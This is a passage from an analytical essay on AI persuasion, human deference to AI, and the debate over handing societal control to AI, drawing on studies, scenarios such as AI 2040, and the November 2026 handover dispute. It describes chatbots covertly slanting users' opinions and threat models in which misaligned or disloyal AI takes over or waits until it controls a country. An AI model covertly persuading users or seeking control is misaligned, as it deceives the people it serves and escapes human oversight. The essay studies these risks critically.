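The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added features that steered people towards economic topics. This rarity explains only part of the gap. Among people who did encounter its arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Brief remarks make weak arguments, and the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income when it came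 up, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Persuasion also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people had heard the covert arguments weeks before their opinions were measured, so the two studies are compatible. AI can be very persuasive in a long conversation about an issue, but has much less effect when it covertly inserts its arguments into a conversation about something else.

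Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. But Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot's arguments restrained and didn't train it specifically to persuade. A company that pushed harder might persuade users more, at a greater risk of being discovered.

None of this protects the teacher much, because she raises the subject herself and wants to discuss it at length. In a side experiment closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or instructed to favour social media. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments on basic income, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. The rarity of political conversations therefore protects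 people more from a chatbot with a political agenda than from one that gives slanted advice on the questions they bring to it.

### Relying on a better judge

People rely on doctors and maps without feeling that they have surrendered their autonomy. If an AI gives a teacher better advice than her friends do, asking it and following its advice could be a sensible choice of her own. Trying to protect her autonomy by refusing to advise her would itself be rather paternalistic.

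Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They do not count deference as disempowering in itself, and they do not think someone loses empowerment by forgetting how to navigate by the stars if she has satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill matters only if a person needs it to see her situation accurately, to judge what she values or to act on it. They add that people in an acute crisis need safety before empowerment.

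But a map only helps the teacher reach a place she has already chosen. Whether to leave her job depends partly on facts, such as her pension, and partly on how much she cares about money, her pupils and her evenings. An AI may well have more information about the pension than she does, but it can only guess at her priorities.

An AI that had read ten years of a person's messages might predict her regrets better than she could, and she might reasonably decide to trust it. Her choice to defer would be autonomous, at least at first. It would be less clearly autonomous after the AI had spent years shaping what she wanted, because its predictions could come true by changing her.

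Doctors also work under safeguards that chatbots largely lack. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has great potential to disempower patients, since she controls both their treatment and much of what they understand about their illness. Doctors therefore receive long ethical training and have a duty to respect patients' choices. Patients can also get a second opinion from another doctor, whereas a second chatbot may have been trained on much the same data as the first.

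### Conditions for acceptable reliance

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez propose designing AI so that people keep their autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or teaching. They want designers to specify the AI's role carefully, help users reflect on their own practice, and build in "defeaters", philosophers' term for information that gives someone reason to doubt a conclusion. For example, an AI advising a teacher about a quarrel with her headmaster could remind her that it has heard only her side.

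The other research suggests further conditions. Sharma and colleagues worry most about people deferring to AI without informed consent or adequate safeguards, so the teacher should know whom the AI serves and whether anyone profits from its advice. The AI should ask what she values before recommending anything. She also needs a source of information besides the AI.

How much skill a person should keep depends on what would happen if the AI failed. A doctor who can no longer find growths unaided may miss a cancer, so regular practice without AI is worth the effort. It probably isn't for someone who can't read a paper map and may only arrive late. Tools can also be built to preserve skill, as one AI tutor did by withholding answers from students.

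A user who sees only her own conversations cannot detect a slight slant in a chatbot's advice. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for changes in its answers. An audit could find a slant towards advising people to resign, even if each piece of advice looked reasonable by itself.

### What individual data cannot show

Even if every user met these conditions, people could still lose influence over society. The teacher might think clearly, choose freely and never regret her decision while schools replaced teachers with AI and governments stopped needing the taxes teachers pay. The rate of disempowering conversations therefore does not show whether gradual disempowerment is happening.

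Sharma and colleagues suggest one way human augmentation and domination by AI could be connected. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it. If the AI shifts the values expressed in their joint work, more and more of the economy and culture could reflect values that nobody chose. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not test this. Researchers would have to follow organisations over years and compare what they produce with and without AI.

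Small effects can also add up when millions of people consult the same system. Velez and colleagues point out that a shift of the size they found could matter in a close election. If a widely used AI leaned slightly towards telling teachers to resign, a country could run short of teachers without anyone having decided that it should, even if each teacher who left had good reasons.

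## Handing control to AI by choice

A country could also decide, openly and after years of debate, to put an AI in charge of everything, including its schools. Such a handover is voluntary, unlike a takeover, and deliberate, unlike gradual disempowerment. Ordinary delegation is also deliberate, but it covers a particular job, and the people who delegate the job still decide its purpose and can take it back.

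If voters themselves installed the steward that cannot be removed, that was a handover. Installing the removable steward is delegation on a very large scale, and it would become a handover if voters gave up their right to dismiss it.

### Degrees of handover

Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover" describes five versions of handover, ranging from limited roles for AI to a godlike AI that governs as it likes. Teslo reads him as favouring the last, which Alexander calls "God". If people built such an AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the right goals, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity. They could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

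A country could stop well short of that:

| What the AI decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|
| How to run the hospitals | The hospitals' aims and budget, and everything outside them |
| How to run the whole administration | The laws and the aims of policy |
| The laws and the aims of policy, within a constitution | The constitution |
| Everything, including what is good for people | Nothing that the AI cannot overrule |

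How long an AI keeps control is separate from how much it controls. A country could give an AI control of everything in the last row for a month, or of only its hospitals permanently.

Supporters of handover want people to survive and live well. Teslo distinguishes them from "successionists", who would accept the end of humanity if something better took its place. She has overheard people in San Francisco express this view, though she does not think it is common.

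In practice, a deliberate handover is harder to tell apart from drift. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of what the original authors call a very rough draft, describes a narrower "handoff" in which an AI company lets its AI systems do virtually all the work of designing their successors, deal with outside risks and make the strategic decisions. The original authors want companies to do this deliberately, at a point they have chosen and tested for. But they expect companies to keep building more capable AI until people are too slow to follow what it is doing, so that control passes without anyone deciding to give it up.

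### The path in *AI 2040*

Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the most concrete account of a handover. The group writes detailed scenarios about AI, and this one describes its preferred policy, "Plan A". Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation, not a prediction, when they announced it in July. Their subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

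In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. They declare their computing facilities, pause the training of new models, and resume only under rules that make all AI research public. Dozens of companies then catch up with the leaders, so none can get far ahead. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each side can undo the other's progress. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces will move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China will destroy the data centres first. America will likewise destroy its data centres in Mongolia before China can seize them. At the end of the plan, people hand control to AI once they are certain that it is fully aligned.

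The plan therefore keeps AI progress reversible for years, but its last step depends on certainty. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author defends that step, arguing that by then AI might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems, including how to define torture precisely enough to ban it everywhere. The co-author also concedes that such AI may be very difficult to build and may not come about by default, and wishes the group had thought about this more carefully.

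The roadmap sets a more exact condition for trusting AI with its own future. The first AI systems to take over must be aligned, wise and competent enough to make successors that are better in all three respects. It is not enough for each generation to be nearly as good as the last. Suppose AI systems design fifty generations of successors, each with a 1% chance of being given the wrong goals. The chance that all fifty are given the right goals is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, that chance rises to about 98%.

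People would have to judge whether the first generation met this condition, and they might have little time to do so. The roadmap assumes a less cautious world than Plan A's. In that world, a responsible company leads its competitors by a year at most. The roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely result, even if the company follows the roadmap's advice.

### The case for a handover

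Some supporters of handing control to AI think of the state as a service. Most people never meet the officials who pay their pensions or inspect their water, and few would mind if a machine did the work better. The same reasoning seems to apply to higher offices, but those offices also decide whose interests come first when interests conflict. An AI that pays pensions on time is plainly better than an official who pays them late, but nobody can check in the same way whether a country should raise pensions or cut taxes for the young.

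A more urgent argument is that a better decision-maker would save lives. According to Mills, Dario Amodei and others at Anthropic think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Proponents compare this to driving, which they say people should do far less, if at all, once statistics show that driverless cars are safer.

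The statistics on cars come from millions of separate journeys, and a manufacturer can recall a faulty model, but a country makes a permanent handover only once. Delay would still lead to deaths, so whether to wait depends on what people would gain from it. Suppose the irremovable steward would save 10,000 lives a year, so that ten more years of testing would mean 100,000 more deaths. If the testing cut the chance of installing a bad ruler from 5% to 1%, it would save lives on average provided a bad ruler would kill more than 100,000 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5 million people. If the testing cut the chance only from 5% to 4.9%, a bad ruler would have to kill more than 100 million people, which is more than the population of most countries.

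If only lives count, the argument for waiting depends on whether people can learn much about an AI's goals in the meantime. Someone who thinks no test could ever catch a disloyal AI has no reason to spend ten years testing one. She could hand over control immediately or never, depending on how likely she thought disloyalty was.

Handover also looks better to people who compare it with rule by the AI's owners rather than with democracy. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies race and somehow succeed in aligning their AI, a tiny group or even one person will control the only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the options the AI offered them would amount to taking over the world. An AI that served everyone might treat people better than one that obeyed those few, but the same few would probably decide what "serving everyone" meant when they built it.

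The last argument for handing over control is that competition will leave no stable alternative. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations which give more of themselves to the machines have done best for decades, whatever their original goals. This describes the pressure well, but it does not show that giving in would be good, any more than an arms race shows that every country benefits from more weapons.

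### The comparison with the aristocracy

One reply to "Gradual Disempowerment" is that people may lose power peacefully, but this need not be bad. European aristocrats once ran their countries and now mostly don't, yet few people regard their decline as a catastrophe. Many of their descendants live longer and more comfortably than they did. Duvenaud used them as a warning because they missed out on most of the new industrial wealth, but people can miss out on wealth and still live well.

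The comparison shows that a group can permanently lose its power without coming to harm. British lords who lost their veto over legislation became subject to laws made by other people, but the loss was tolerable because they kept their property, could use the courts and eventually had the same vote as everyone else. Under the irremovable steward, nobody would have even an ordinary voter's power to change the government.

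The decline also did good by giving power to people who had lacked it. A handover takes power from everyone, including their descendants. Someone who thinks AI systems have interests of their own might see them as the next group with a claim to a share of power, but that would support sharing power with them, not surrendering all of it.

Even in Britain the change was not entirely voluntary. The House of Lords gave up its veto in 1911 after the government threatened to have the king create enough new lords to outvote the old ones. The lords could still bargain over the terms. People considering a handover to AI can also bargain now, but could not afterwards.

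### The case against

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. Alexander's condition is that people determine this to their own satisfaction, but they could still be wrong, especially if the AI benefits from convincing them. A godlike AI that turned out badly might last as long as civilisation, whereas a bad elected government lasts until the next election. Sparrow would object even if the AI turned out well, because people would still be living under a master.

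Her other main complaint is that most of humanity has not consented. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) writes, "I do not consent." He is not an AI specialist, and he wrote the essay shortly before his daughter's birth because he did not want to watch her grow up in a future that other people had designed.

Zhou also argues that no AI could be aligned with humanity, because humanity has no single will to align with. Each person and each group is a coalition of conflicting wills. A ruler that settled those conflicts permanently would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist.

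He is replying in part to coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal in AI safety that would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter defends a cautious version. The AI would act only where a person's many possible future selves agreed, and would ask what those selves would do to help her as she is now. That removes some of the conflict within a person but does little about conflict between people, where the AI would have to either leave the matter alone or side with one of them.

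However, some losers, such as slaveholders, ought to lose permanently. *AI 2040* proposes rules against slavery and torture that would apply everywhere in space. Zhou's argument is more convincing on questions where reasonable people keep disagreeing, such as how to raise children. A losing party in a democracy can accept defeat on such questions partly because it may win next time.

Dean Ball of OpenAI rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy" as such. In the Harvard lecture that he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he also argued that believers in a handover have a poor record of prediction. The Harvard Crimson reported him as saying that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have expected far more unemployment and human disempowerment than there is. This is evidence against the claim that a handover is inevitable within a few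 years. It is weaker evidence about what will happen when AI can do the rest of people's work. Ball acknowledged that if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones, many foundations of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

### What the public wants

Support for a handover seems to be concentrated among people who work on AI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) accuses the effective altruism movement, which many AI safety researchers come from, of being too open to the idea. In a later post, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, he cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Her estimate is based on personal impressions, so the true figure could be well outside that range.

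Williams also writes that a handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. That is easy to believe, but how many people object would depend on which handover a pollster described. People would probably answer "Should AI rule humanity?" differently from "Should an AI run the hospitals if it saved 10,000 lives a year?" A useful poll would include a question about each row of the table above, then repeat each question with the added condition that nobody could reverse the decision. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues helps little here because it covered only tasks in people's own lives and work.

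### Whether opponents have another plan

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

He tests this on a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI who wants people to stay in control. Barak would use trusted AI to monitor other AI and to stay ahead of any misaligned systems, so that those systems never become capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the post but points out that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. The limits OpenAI proposed in November 2026 have the same gap.

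Ball's alternative is for people to use AI to expand their own abilities and become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". The roadmap considers a far more radical form of this, in which researchers copy human brains into computers so that human minds can work at the speed of AI. One author guesses, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. Human minds would then be in charge, but probably only a few, and everyone else would have to trust them.

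If Mowshowitz is right, his challenge supports stopping as much as it supports a handover. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a pause but thinks that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. It points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, collapsed after thirty years. A pause could also make the next race faster. One commenter on *AI 2040* observes that if factories kept producing better chips during the pause, developers would have far more computing power when they resumed. The commenter would therefore cut chip production too.

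A company could also pause by itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company stop researching more capable AI, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows. This limits what the company loses by trying. The pause lasts only if competitors join, so it cannot replace a handover as a long-term plan.

Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, describes the plan as a floor and invites readers to ask whether any politician's proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good. That is a fair demand to make of someone who proposes a rival plan for superintelligence, but less fair to someone who simply refuses to hand control to AI. People can refuse to give up control permanently before they have an alternative, although they then have to find one.

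### The dispute of November 2026

Mills's report for Axios on 25 November made the disagreement public. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told her that some of the staff had reached a consensus in favour of handing over authority. She also described an old company slide that had emerged in litigation, with a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Rival executives had been distancing themselves from such views without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Both have a commercial reason to make a competitor look dangerous. Axios called the critics "top AI executives", a phrase that Mowshowitz says is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI.

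Castro reports in Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed the "silent consensus" that Ball describes.

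Several of Amodei's earlier remarks fit his distinction. In February he told the New York Times that people will really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That could mean only driving or surgery. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mowshowitz thinks the denial fits Amodei's public record. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best, since anyone who uses an AI to write code gives it some power to decide. He also doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, went through full corporate approval, and notes that Amodei was not the speaker.

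Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He presented this as one possibility and added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values, but it still fits poorly with the distinction because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

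The report and the denial can both be true, because some employees' views may differ from the chief executive's. The distinction between delegating tasks and handing over control needs a further condition, because a country could give an AI its whole government one task at a time, such as collecting a tax, paying a pension or scheduling an operation. This would remain delegation only as long as people could still set the aims and take the work back. The democratic processes Amodei insists on would preserve that ability, but only if they still worked once AI was doing most of the governing.

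### Conditions for a legitimate handover

Supporters usually require proof that the AI is aligned, and much depends on who judges it. The company that built the AI wants to deploy it. Outside experts may not understand the AI, and may have to rely on other AI systems to check it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have already automated. Outsiders could then at least see how much of the evidence still came from people.

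Broad consent is harder to obtain than a majority. If 70% of a country's voters turn out for a referendum and 52% of them vote for an AI steward, only about 36% of the electorate has agreed to it. Ordinary laws can pass with less support because opponents can campaign to repeal them. Opponents of a permanent handover could not reverse it, which is a reason to require far more than a majority. But even if 99% of 50 million people agreed, half a million would not have. The AI would also have to stay out of the campaign, given how persuasive AI already is.

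Dissenters might keep a region where people govern themselves. One commenter on *AI 2040* suggests a roughly similar right of exit for people living under a dogmatic regime. Such a region would make the majority's decision much easier to defend, but it would stay independent only as long as the neighbouring superintelligence respected its independence.

A trial period would show whether the AI steward was competent, but much less about the risk of rare disasters. If it governed for thirty years without a disaster, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 10%. Ruling out an annual risk above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The country could instead accumulate those years by trying the steward in 1,000 towns for three years, but copies of the same AI may share the same flaw, and a disloyal one would wait to act until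 it controlled the whole country.

Limiting which institutions an AI controls would leave people with some bargaining power. They could hand over the hospitals and the tax office but keep the army, the elections and the data centres on which the AI runs. An AI that controlled the budget could still weaken the institutions outside its remit, for example by deciding that there was no money to train army officers. Someone other than the AI should also decide which matters fall within its remit.

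The remaining condition is a right of return, the ability of people to take their authority back. If they can, the AI is a removable steward, and the arrangement is closer to delegation than to a handover. The right is much weaker if it depends on the AI's willingness to honour it. Zhou hopes that if enough people write about what they want, a machine that has been handed "the pen that writes the story of our species" might return it, though he would prefer that nobody had the opportunity to give it away.

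The other conditions can also be less demanding if voters can reverse their decision. They need less proof beforehand, and a smaller majority may be enough. Without that option, the proof would have to be nearly perfect, and no amount of consent from the living would settle the matter for people born later.

### Whether one generation may bind the next

John Stuart Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. People who voted to hand control to AI permanently would be doing something similar, both to themselves and to their grandchildren.

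Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he used mortality tables to estimate that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Madison replied that one generation often takes on debts for the benefit of the next, and that a government with a fixed expiry date would be unstable.

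Supporters of a handover can use Madison's first point. A steward that had cured most diseases would be a valuable inheritance, and refusing to install it would also impose a choice on later people, some of whom would die of those diseases. Parents routinely make lasting choices for their children, such as when a couple emigrates and thereby decides which language their children will grow up speaking.

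An earlier generation can shape a later one's circumstances without taking away its power to change them. The children of emigrants can move back, and Americans can amend the constitution that Madison helped to write. Some permanent rules even protect that power. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which limits what later voters can change so that they can keep voting. Permanently handing control to AI would take away later generations' power to change their circumstances.

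People could also bind their descendants one family at a time. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter asks what would stop a believer from telling an obedient AI to keep her faithful to her religion forever. Others might copy her to prove their loyalty, and parents might ask for the same for their children. Another participant suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. This rule would be hard to apply to handing control to an AI, because nobody has lived under a superintelligence.

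If a handover to an AI steward expired every 19 years, it would meet Jefferson's objection to one generation binding the next. Letting voters renew it would reduce Madison's worry about instability. The second generation of voters would need officials who could do the steward's work, and some account of life before the steward that it had not written.
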